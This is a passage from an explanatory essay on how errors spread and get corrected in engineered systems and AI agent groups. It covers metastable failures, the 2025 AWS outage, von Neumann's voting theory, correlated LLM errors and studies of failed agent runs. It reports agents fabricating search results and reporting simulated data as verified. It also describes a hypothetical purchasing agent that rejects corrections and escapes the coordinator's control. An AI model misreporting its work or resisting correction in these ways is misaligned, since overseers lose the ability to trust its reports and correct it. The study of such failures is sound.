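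Critics objected that the researchers had chosen organisations with good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear arsenal, whose safety record looked excellent, and found a series of near-accidents that he took as support for Perrow. The two theories are hard to test against each other because Perrow claimed that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent. The carrier research does show that the technology doesn't determine how tightly parts are coupled. Stopping a landing creates slack that isn't in the flight schedule. An autonomous system could also create slack by pausing where that is safe, but some processes, such as the cooling of a reactor core, can't wait.

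### Failures that outlast their cause

In computing, safeguards can themselves couple subsystems. A program that gets no answer from a server usually tries again, which makes sense when the failure is isolated. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80, and that a client whose request fails tries twice more. A short surge then creates a queue so long that every request expires before the server answers it. Each of the 80 original requests now becomes three, so 240 arrive every second. The overload continues after the surge ends because the server spends its time on requests that have already expired. Operators have to cut the original requests to below 33 a second before the queue can clear.

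*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a surge or a faulty update, and persists after the trigger has gone because the system's own reactions sustain it. Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the failure as the root cause, since removing the trigger does not end the failure. Brooker (2021), an engineer who works on such systems, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and others have long known about problems of this kind.

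In the example, the server is stable below 33 requests a second, because it recovers from any temporary surge. Between 33 and 100 it is vulnerable. It handles its normal load and recovers from small disturbances, but it does not recover from a large enough one. Like an actuator of limited strength, it has a growth factor below 1 for small errors and above 1 for large ones, so quick recoveries from small faults do not show that it would recover from a large one.

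Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers, lets the service accept 3,000 requests a second because the cache handles 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Running the system below its limits, as the commenter who replied to Petillo proposed, would work here, but the service would have to turn away nine tenths of its customers or buy ten times as much database capacity.

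Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and engineers had to reduce the load directly to end over 55 per cent of the 22. Most of those with a reported duration lasted between 1.5 and 73.5 hours. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures. Companies publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so these figures do not measure how often systems fail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in large computing services, and that metastable failures are rare exceptions.

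### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage that many companies' services run on. Its data centres in Northern Virginia had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how automation meant to keep the database service DynamoDB available took it offline.

DynamoDB is an AWS database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. One program, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in separate locations so that the others can continue if one fails. The fault could occur only after an unlucky sequence of events.

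1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest.
3. The second Enactor began to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. At the same moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
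5. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. All the addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion, at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers found the source within an hour and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Each Enactor had followed its rules. Running multiple Enactors protected the service against the loss of one but also allowed two of them to interfere with each other.

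Restoring the database, DynamoDB, did not end the outage. AWS's service for renting virtual computers, EC2, uses a manager program that must check each physical server every few minutes and renew a lease on it. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for two and a half hours. When the database returned, the manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the recovery work sustained the overload after the trigger had gone. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

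The backlog then reached the program that connects new virtual computers to the network. Some of these computers started without a working connection and failed their health checks, even though the equipment behind them was sound. The health-check system repeatedly removed them from service and restored them when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and automatic safeguards took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned those safeguards off, and the healthy equipment returned to service. EC2 was fully working again at 1:50 p.m.

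During the outage, virtual computers that were already running kept running. Most of the damage stayed in one region because AWS builds its regions to be largely separate, so customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. The fault did cross regions through one hidden link. For about an hour and a half, some users of the Redshift database around the world could not log in because a defect made every region consult a service in Virginia.

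In the coupling calculation, AWS's repairs mostly lower the fraction of an error that one part can pass to the next. The company did this by switching off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one failed health check can remove, and a limit on incoming work that tightens as the queue grows.

### Errors in groups of AI agents

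Errors can also spread between AI agents in a group. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a false assumption can stay in one agent's memory until another agent reuses it. The best-known figures on how much groups amplify errors come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of group. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave groups and single agents equal computing budgets. It reports that groups of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and groups with a central coordinator 4.4 times.

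Kim and colleagues estimated those figures from the amount of text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The ratio of failure rates, which the paper also gives, is only about 1.1 to 1.3, so independent groups do not fail 17 times as often.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported "error amplification" |
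|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the second. A proof in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also implies that Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. If n agents work independently and the group fails when any of them makes a mistake, the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent. For example, four agents that each fail 10 per cent of the time fail as a group 34 per cent of the time, or 3.4 times as often. Kim and colleagues' main tests used no more than four agents, so the ratio could not have exceeded four. The independent agents also never exchanged messages, so they could not have passed errors to one another.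 In Kim and colleagues' own statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success once the other measures of coordination were included.

In the study, groups in which members or a coordinator reviewed the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents on average, whereas independent groups made 4.6 per cent more. The number of turns a group needed also grew faster than the number of agents. By the fitted curve, going from four agents to eight would triple the turns needed. On a fixed budget, each agent in a larger group therefore has less capacity left for the task. Adding agents can make a system worse in this way even if errors do not compound.

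Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured the spread of errors more directly. They gave groups of agents questions that required combining facts from several documents, and inserted a factual error into the material. When only one agent received the error, the accuracy of the final answers fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The groups absorbed most local errors but had little defence against a shared one, an example of common-cause failure.

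The arrangement of the agents also mattered. In the shared-error test, accuracy fell from 34 to 28 per cent in a group that revised its work in rounds of feedback, and from 38 to 8 per cent in a group that used the same model but connected its agents in a mesh. Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent responded to errors in its input and combined these responses along the group's connections, much as the coupling calculation does. They used the result to predict how far errors would spread in each condition. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ones, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the connections, but the predicted sizes were less accurate. These were small groups with a fixed order of work, so an error could pass through only a limited number of agents before the task ended. In a system that runs continuously, an error could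 return to agents it had already passed through.

### Outages and loss of control

When a subsystem stops doing its job during an outage, whoever is in charge can still repair it, replace it or switch it off. They have lost control if it keeps acting and they can't do any of these things, even if it intends no harm.

An agent that buys parts for an automated factory might keep ordering ones the factory does not need because of a wrong stock count. The coordinating system sends a corrected count, but the agent rejects it as a faulty reading. The coordinator starts a replacement agent, but suppliers still accept the old agent's orders because its account is valid. The coordinator then shuts down the old agent, but a maintenance program that restarts anything that has stopped brings it back. This is an expensive fault if the coordinator can cancel the account or change the maintenance program,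 but a loss of control over purchasing if it can do neither.

By this standard AWS had a severe outage but did not lose control, since its engineers could limit, restart and switch off every program involved. The automation could not restore the address records once they were inconsistent, so a system without people would have needed another way to do what the engineers did. The engineers' control was also vulnerable, because some of their internal tools depended on DynamoDB and they had to get these working again before they could complete the recovery. To keep control, a system needs a way to reach each of its parts that does not depend on the part that has failed.

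The size of a disruption is a poor guide to whether anyone has lost control. Engineers may be able to end an outage that millions of people notice, but an unsupervised agent with a valid account may go unnoticed for weeks. In 2026, AI developers running large numbers of their own agents lost track of what some of them were doing, though the cause they reported was not accumulated noise.

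## Redundancy and the errors it cannot cancel

AWS ran three copies of the Enactor so that its database would keep working if one failed. Redundancy works well when a failed component stops. A component that keeps running and gives wrong answers is harder to handle, because the system has to choose between conflicting answers. Engineers usually have the system choose by a vote among the copies.

### Majority voting

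Suppose three components do the same calculation, and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. If each component fails with probability p, independently of the others, the group fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The first term covers cases where exactly two components fail, and the second covers cases where all three fail. If each component fails 1 per cent of the time, the group fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, or 34 times less often than one component.

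An engineer can then treat each group of three as a single component and take a vote among three groups. Nine components arranged this way fail about 0.27 times in a million, and 27 components about twice in ten trillion.

Majority voting reduces failures when each component fails less than 50 per cent of the time and increases them when each fails more often, provided the voter itself never fails. If each component fails 60 per cent of the time, a group of three fails 65 per cent of the time, and every further layer of voting brings failure closer to certainty.

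### Voters that fail too

Early computers used vacuum tubes that broke often, and a voter made of tubes was no more reliable than the machine's other parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a designer can achieve when every part sometimes fails.

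He started with a memory cell that stores a yes or a no by repeatedly passing it back to itself. If the cell errs in 1 per cent of cycles, the probability that it still holds the right value is about 57 per cent after 100 cycles and close to 50 per cent after 500. The information is lost even though no error makes the next one more likely.

Now let a voter err with probability ε, and let each of its three inputs be wrong with probability η. Its output is wrong with probability

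ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

If the output of each vote feeds into another vote through many layers, the error rate settles at a level that depends on ε. It settles at 1.03 per cent when voters err 1 per cent of the time, and at about 11 per cent when they err 8 per cent of the time. If ε is one in six or more, the error rate drifts to 50 per cent and the output no longer depends on the input.

This threshold is the value of ε at which the growth factor from the earlier sections reaches 1. When ε is 1 per cent, each layer multiplies a small extra error in its inputs by about 0.06. The factor rises to 0.48 when ε is 8 per cent, and to exactly 1 when ε is one in six.

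Stacked votes stop errors from accumulating along a chain, but they can't push the final error below ε, because the result can never be more reliable than the last voter. They also require an enormous number of parts. Each vote needs three independent inputs, which means three copies of everything that came before it, so every extra step triples the size of the machine. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

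His solution was to carry each message on a bundle of wires instead of a single one. The message is yes if at least 93 per cent of the wires are on and no if at most 7 per cent are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage reduces the number of wrong wires. In the simplest version, a gate sets each new wire to the majority value of three wires picked at random from the old bundle. If 7 per cent of the old wires are wrong and each gate errs 0.5 per cent of the time, about 1.9 per cent of the new wires are wrong.

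With gates of that quality, the chance of a malfunction depends on bundle size as follows. The figures include a later editor's correction of the original arithmetic.

| Wires per bundle | Chance of a malfunction in one operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in ten billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

A designer can therefore make failure as rare as they like by adding wires to each bundle, but only if the gates err less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. That threshold is specific to this design, and von Neumann's other constructions had different ones.

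A computer with 2,500 tubes would still have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of his day. But reliability rises steeply once a design is past the threshold, and a quarter more wires would have made the same computer 1,600 times more reliable. Gács (1986), who continued this line of theory, notes that stored information decays during a computation unless the machine actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable parts requires massive parallelism.

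### A transition in reliability for AI

The futurist Anders Sandberg applied the threshold idea to AI in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025). He suggested that AI may go through "a kind of transition in reliability". Below the threshold error rate, developers could combine many unreliable runs into a system that almost never fails. The system would be wasteful at first, but would become smaller and cheaper as the models improved. Sandberg said that nobody knows where the threshold is, but that AI might cross it within a few years because companies are working hard to make systems reliable enough to finish long programming tasks.

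He presented this as a guess, and it is a reason to expect progress rather than a measurement of it. His short version of the theorem, three gates and a majority vote repeated as often as necessary, also leaves out the voter's own errors. Von Neumann had to use bundles because of those errors.

This omission matters less for AI, because when several runs of a language model vote, an ordinary program counts the votes and makes far fewer mistakes than the model. The threshold is then close to 50 per cent, as it would be with a perfect voter. Many models already exceed it by a wide margin on questions with a definite answer. If reliability has not risen sharply everywhere as a result, the likely reason is that the runs' errors are not independent. Von Neumann's calculation assumed independent failures for simplicity, but he remarked that it would be a good deal more realistic to let malfunctions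 depend on one another.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the three components still fail 1 per cent of the time each, but a tenth of those failures have a common cause, such as a power cut, that hits all three at once. The common cause occurs 0.1 per cent of the time, and voting cannot correct it. The remaining failures, at 0.9 per cent per component, are independent and defeat the vote about 0.024 per cent of the time. The group therefore fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, which makes it 8 times as reliable as a single component, instead of 34 times if all failures were independent.

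| Share of failures with a common cause | Failure rate of three components | Gain over one component | Greatest gain with any number of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030% | 34 times | unlimited |
| 1% | 0.039% | 26 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.51% | 2 times | 2 times |

The commenter who replied to Petillo proposed using spare resources for backups. The last column shows the limit of this approach. If a tenth of the failures are common to all copies, three copies already achieve most of the possible gain, and a million would add hardly anything more. Reducing failures much further would require removing the common cause.

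Common causes of failure can be hard to see in advance. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft crash in which a single vibration disabled all three redundant parts of a system.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so running three copies protects against broken hardware but not against bad code. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system chooses among their outputs by vote. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

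Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been thoroughly checked in earlier experiments.

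Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

Their counts of joint failures also show how much voting would have helped. Averaged over all possible groups of three programs, at least two failed on about 37 tests per million, a rate 19 times lower than the average single program's. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 per million, an improvement of more than 600 times over a single program. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 30.

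The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

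The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned against generalising from it. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defends the work against criticism from supporters of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not claim that the method never works.

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot show whether redundant programs fail together rarely enough for the most critical systems. If two programs must fail together no more than once in a billion hours, one test computer would need over 100,000 years on average to see one such failure.

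Some systems run two versions of a program and stop if they disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Comparing two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, but it can detect a fault that only one of them has, which is enough wherever stopping is safe.

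### Language models that make the same mistake

Extra versions of a program used to be expensive because people had to write them. Language models have made them cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. A system can also take a vote among several models' answers. Both uses help less when the models make similar mistakes.

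In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice answers to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may be common to all of them, which would make voting less effective at correcting them.

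A vote among models can pick the right answer even when most of them are wrong, unless too many agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose six of 15 models are right. If the other nine split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer wins with six votes to three for each wrong answer, but if all nine choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses nine to six.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test from October 2026, shows the second pattern. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. A majority vote of 15 independent voters, each right only 70 per cent of the time, would be right 95 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer,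 but the majority vote could not identify which one.

These figures exaggerate the similarity of the models' mistakes, because some test questions are flawed. When every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models had apparently missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper traced such agreement to flaws in the test. Still, 160 questions are too few to account for most of the similarity. Multiple-choice tests also offer a few tempting wrong options, so models may choose the same wrong answer more often than they would if they wrote their own.

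### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence for redundancy in language models comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that tried to write out a whole solution went wrong within the first few hundred moves.

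The researchers gave each move to a separate call of the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The earlier history was left out, so a record of past errors couldn't make new ones more likely, as it did for the models Sinha and colleagues tested.

For every move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins by a lead of k votes with probability

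1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The model erred about once in a thousand answers. With k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, giving a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing the whole puzzle. With k = 2, the chance would be about 35 per cent. The next table gives the lead needed for at least a 95 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle.

| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed | Average votes per move |
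|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | no lead is enough | – |

This is the same 50 per cent threshold that applies when the voting mechanism itself doesn't fail. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × ln s. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of four instead of three, so it would take about 1,300 times as many votes as the million-step task, which has a thousandth as many steps.

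Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be fully correct, so getting two matching correct answers would take a very long time. By the researchers' formula, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system solved the puzzle without an error. It also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of faulty reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Without the filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of these moves.

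One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for this move, the model read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end and took the largest disc for the top one. Both answers proposed the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so they counted as separate candidates. The right answer eventually won, and extra votes afterwards increased its lead. If the misreading had been somewhat more common, the vote would have selected a wrong answer.

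Meyerson and colleagues had checked for shared errors beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and found no move that it got wrong both times. This was a weak test, because at an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would have contained only about ten errors. The completed puzzle is better evidence that the errors were independent enough, at least for this task.

The task suited the method unusually well. Every position had exactly one correct next move, and a program could compare two answers character by character. The model had complete information about the position, and its error rate stayed about the same regardless of the number of discs. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so they tested only what they call execution. They left insight, their term for inventing plans, for later work.

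In a small follow-up, agents also had to decide how to split the problem, and they voted on both the splits and the answers. They multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with 95 per cent accuracy, better than a single agent. Finding the steps is harder than following them, but multiplication still has only one right answer. A contract or a factory plan can take many acceptable forms, some bad versions look acceptable, and two good ones will almost never match word for word. The researchers suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but this would put an unreliable component back into the voting.

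### Errors that every copy shares

The strategy in the puzzle works only for an even number of discs. With 21 discs, a voting system that followed the same instructions perfectly would make more than two million moves and carry the whole stack to the wrong peg. Voting cancels mistakes in following instructions, as long as those mistakes are random, independent and easy to compare, but it can't cancel a mistake in the instructions themselves, because every voter follows them.

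A simplified world-model has the same effect. In the earlier example of water distribution, the system drained the river because its objective counted only the crops. A thousand copies of that system would all vote to drain it, and the voting would even cancel the random errors that might have left some water behind. If a superintelligence consisted largely of copies of one model, they would all leave out the same things.

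Designers can deliberately make voters more different from one another. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each vote or using different models. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for shared causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. Rewording helps if the mistake comes from the wording. Using different models helps less than the number of models suggests, because they tend to make mistakes in the same places.

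A second model that judges the first model's answers can miss errors that both models make. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. To catch an error that all the models share, a system needs information from outside the models, such as the text of a law or a reading from a river gauge.

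## Monitoring, detection and repair

Outside information corrects an error only if some part of the system detects that the information conflicts with the system's current assumptions and then acts on the conflict. Correction can fail because the monitors cannot detect the error (poor coverage), they detect it too late, or the repair doesn't work.

### How many faults remain

Suppose a large automated system develops 1,000 new faults a day, and its monitors can detect 99.9 per cent of them. The system removes each detectable fault after two days on average, or half of the stock per day. The stock grows until removals equal arrivals:

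steady stock = arrivals per day ÷ share removed per day = 999 ÷ ½ ≈ 2,000

The number of faults in the system stays near 2,000 however long it runs, as long as repair capacity keeps up. If the system could repair only 900 faults a day, the backlog would grow by 99 a day.

Nothing removes the one undetectable fault that arrives each day, so 365 of them remain after a year.

| Coverage | Average time to removal | Detectable faults at any time | Undetectable faults after 1 year | After 10 years |
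|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 days | 1,980 | 3,650 | 36,500 |
| 99.9% | 2 days | 2,000 | 365 | 3,650 |
| 99.9% | 12 hours | 500 | 365 | 3,650 |
| 99.99% | 2 days | 2,000 | 37 | 365 |

Faster repair does not change the last two columns. Undetectable faults stop accumulating only if they fade or if something removes them without detecting them. If the system replaces 1 per cent of its parts every day, whether or not they seem faulty, the undetectable faults level off at about 100. Restarting computers on a schedule works the same way.

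So far the faults only add up. If each undetectable fault also had a 1 per cent chance per day of producing another, they would compound, and there would be about 3,700 after a year instead of 365. For detectable faults, what matters is how many new faults each one causes before its removal:

growth factor = new faults caused per day × days until removal

If each fault causes 0.3 new faults a day, one that lasts two days causes 0.6 new faults on average, and the outbreak dies out. If faults last four days, each causes 1.2 more, and the outbreak spreads. Careless repairs have a similar effect. If one repair in five introduces a new fault, the system needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 repairs for every original fault. If every repair introduced one, the repairs would never end.

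### Failed runs with unused evidence

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced how correction broke down in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and any response. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was two thirds of the run. In 42 per cent of runs the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 per cent an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never performed.

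| What happened in the 95 failed runs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent or tool flagged that something was wrong | 29 |
| Agents responded, usually by retrying or replanning | 34 |
| A response removed the faulty state completely | 0 |

Contradicting evidence existed in 72 per cent of the runs, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. For example, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

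Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the runs, but detection didn't lead to repair. Four responses removed part of the faulty state. Usually, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they soon repeated the same loop in a different form.

Restoring the agent's own state to a point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already corrupted information that several agents shared. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a saved state can be technically intact but contain an outdated plan or a document that has already failed a check. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes restoring the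 environment while letting the agent keep reusable knowledge from the failed attempt, so that it has a reason to act differently.

Wang and colleagues also judged which faults each control could have addressed. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have addressed 74 per cent of them, a fixed statement of the task and its limits 67 per cent, and rechecking beliefs against the environment 43 per cent. Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the figures are estimates of what might have helped.

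The sample included only failed runs. If a repair had worked, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the study, so the zero in the table does not measure how often repair works. The agents did fix some other mistakes. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the fatal fault later than the human labellers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed for another reason.

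The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and no person repeated its work. In 59 per cent of the 88 runs that had a human label, the fault it chose was within one step of the labelled one. Some failures had little to do with the agents. In the larger collection that supplied most of the sample, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

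### Runs that recovered

Estimating how often repair works requires data from successful runs as well as failed ones. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of these, 610 succeeded, and in 71 per cent of the successes the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74 per cent) as in failed ones (72 per cent). But in 92 per cent of the successful runs, the agent responded to at least one such sign before it was too late, compared with 37 per cent of the failed runs.

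Delay made recovery harder. In failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and agents had a median of one more step before the point after which they never recovered. The first visible sign of the error came around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed at step 2 without any message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and saw its first error message at step 23. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent did not recover, so a better agent might still have moved the files.

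They also had another model read unfinished runs and flag those already past recovery. Its flags were right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught only 18 per cent of the unrecoverable runs. It caught 29 per cent when it was also given the task's core requirements, so it had missed some runs because it lacked those requirements.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task 30.5 per cent of the time. The counts in *Failure as a Process* imply a similar rate of 27 per cent (433 recoveries and 1,184 failures). Both studies rely heavily on Terminal-Bench, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

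The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Software-engineering agents overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning 76 per cent of the time, but solved 72 per cent of their tasks because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19 per cent of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe these recovery figures as directional rather than precise, because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

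The same study measured how mistakes follow one another. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. This is a large jump, but it does not amount to runaway growth. If the software figures held throughout a run, the share of wrong steps would settle at

3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 59.6) ≈ 5 per cent

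where 59.6 is the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. For computer use the share would settle at about 11 per cent. Some of the jump may also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as wrong steps cluster in the hard ones even if none causes another.

Counting wrong steps understates the damage, because a step can look correct on its own even when the run has already gone wrong. This was true of the last step in 84 per cent of failed runs. For example, an agent can write good web pages in the wrong folder.

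Developers can train agents to recover from errors. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) started with Qwen3-8B, a small model that made errors in 84 per cent of its runs and corrected all its errors in only 14 per cent of those runs. They looked for places where attempts at the same task had diverged or where the model had gone in circles. At those places, they restored the environment to a saved point, added a hint from a stronger model, and let the agent continue. They rewarded whatever improved the outcome, and removed the hints from the training text so that the model would learn to recover without them.

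Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of errors but hardly changed how often the model recovered from them. Li and Cai's method raised the share of fully corrected runs by a further 2.7 percentage points. The average test score was 39.6 before training, 41.3 after ordinary training and 45.4 with the new method. Even with the new method, the model left errors uncorrected in most of the runs that contained any.

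For agents that run continuously, the error removal rate in the stock calculation is unknown. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that none of the 27 relevant works reports how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeds, how much is lost, or what resources it requires.

### Whether monitors need more machinery than they monitor

Ellen, who presents Landry's case, argues that coverage must stay poor in an advanced AI because each circuit has innumerable small effects on the circuits around it, the hardware beneath it and the world outside, and tracking them all takes many other circuits. Those circuits have side effects of their own, which would take even more circuits to track. Ellen concludes that a system cannot detect and correct all the side effects of its own parts.

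Suppose that monitoring one component takes m components' worth of machinery, and that the monitors need monitoring at the same rate. A system with N working components then needs

N × (1 + m + m² + m³ + …)

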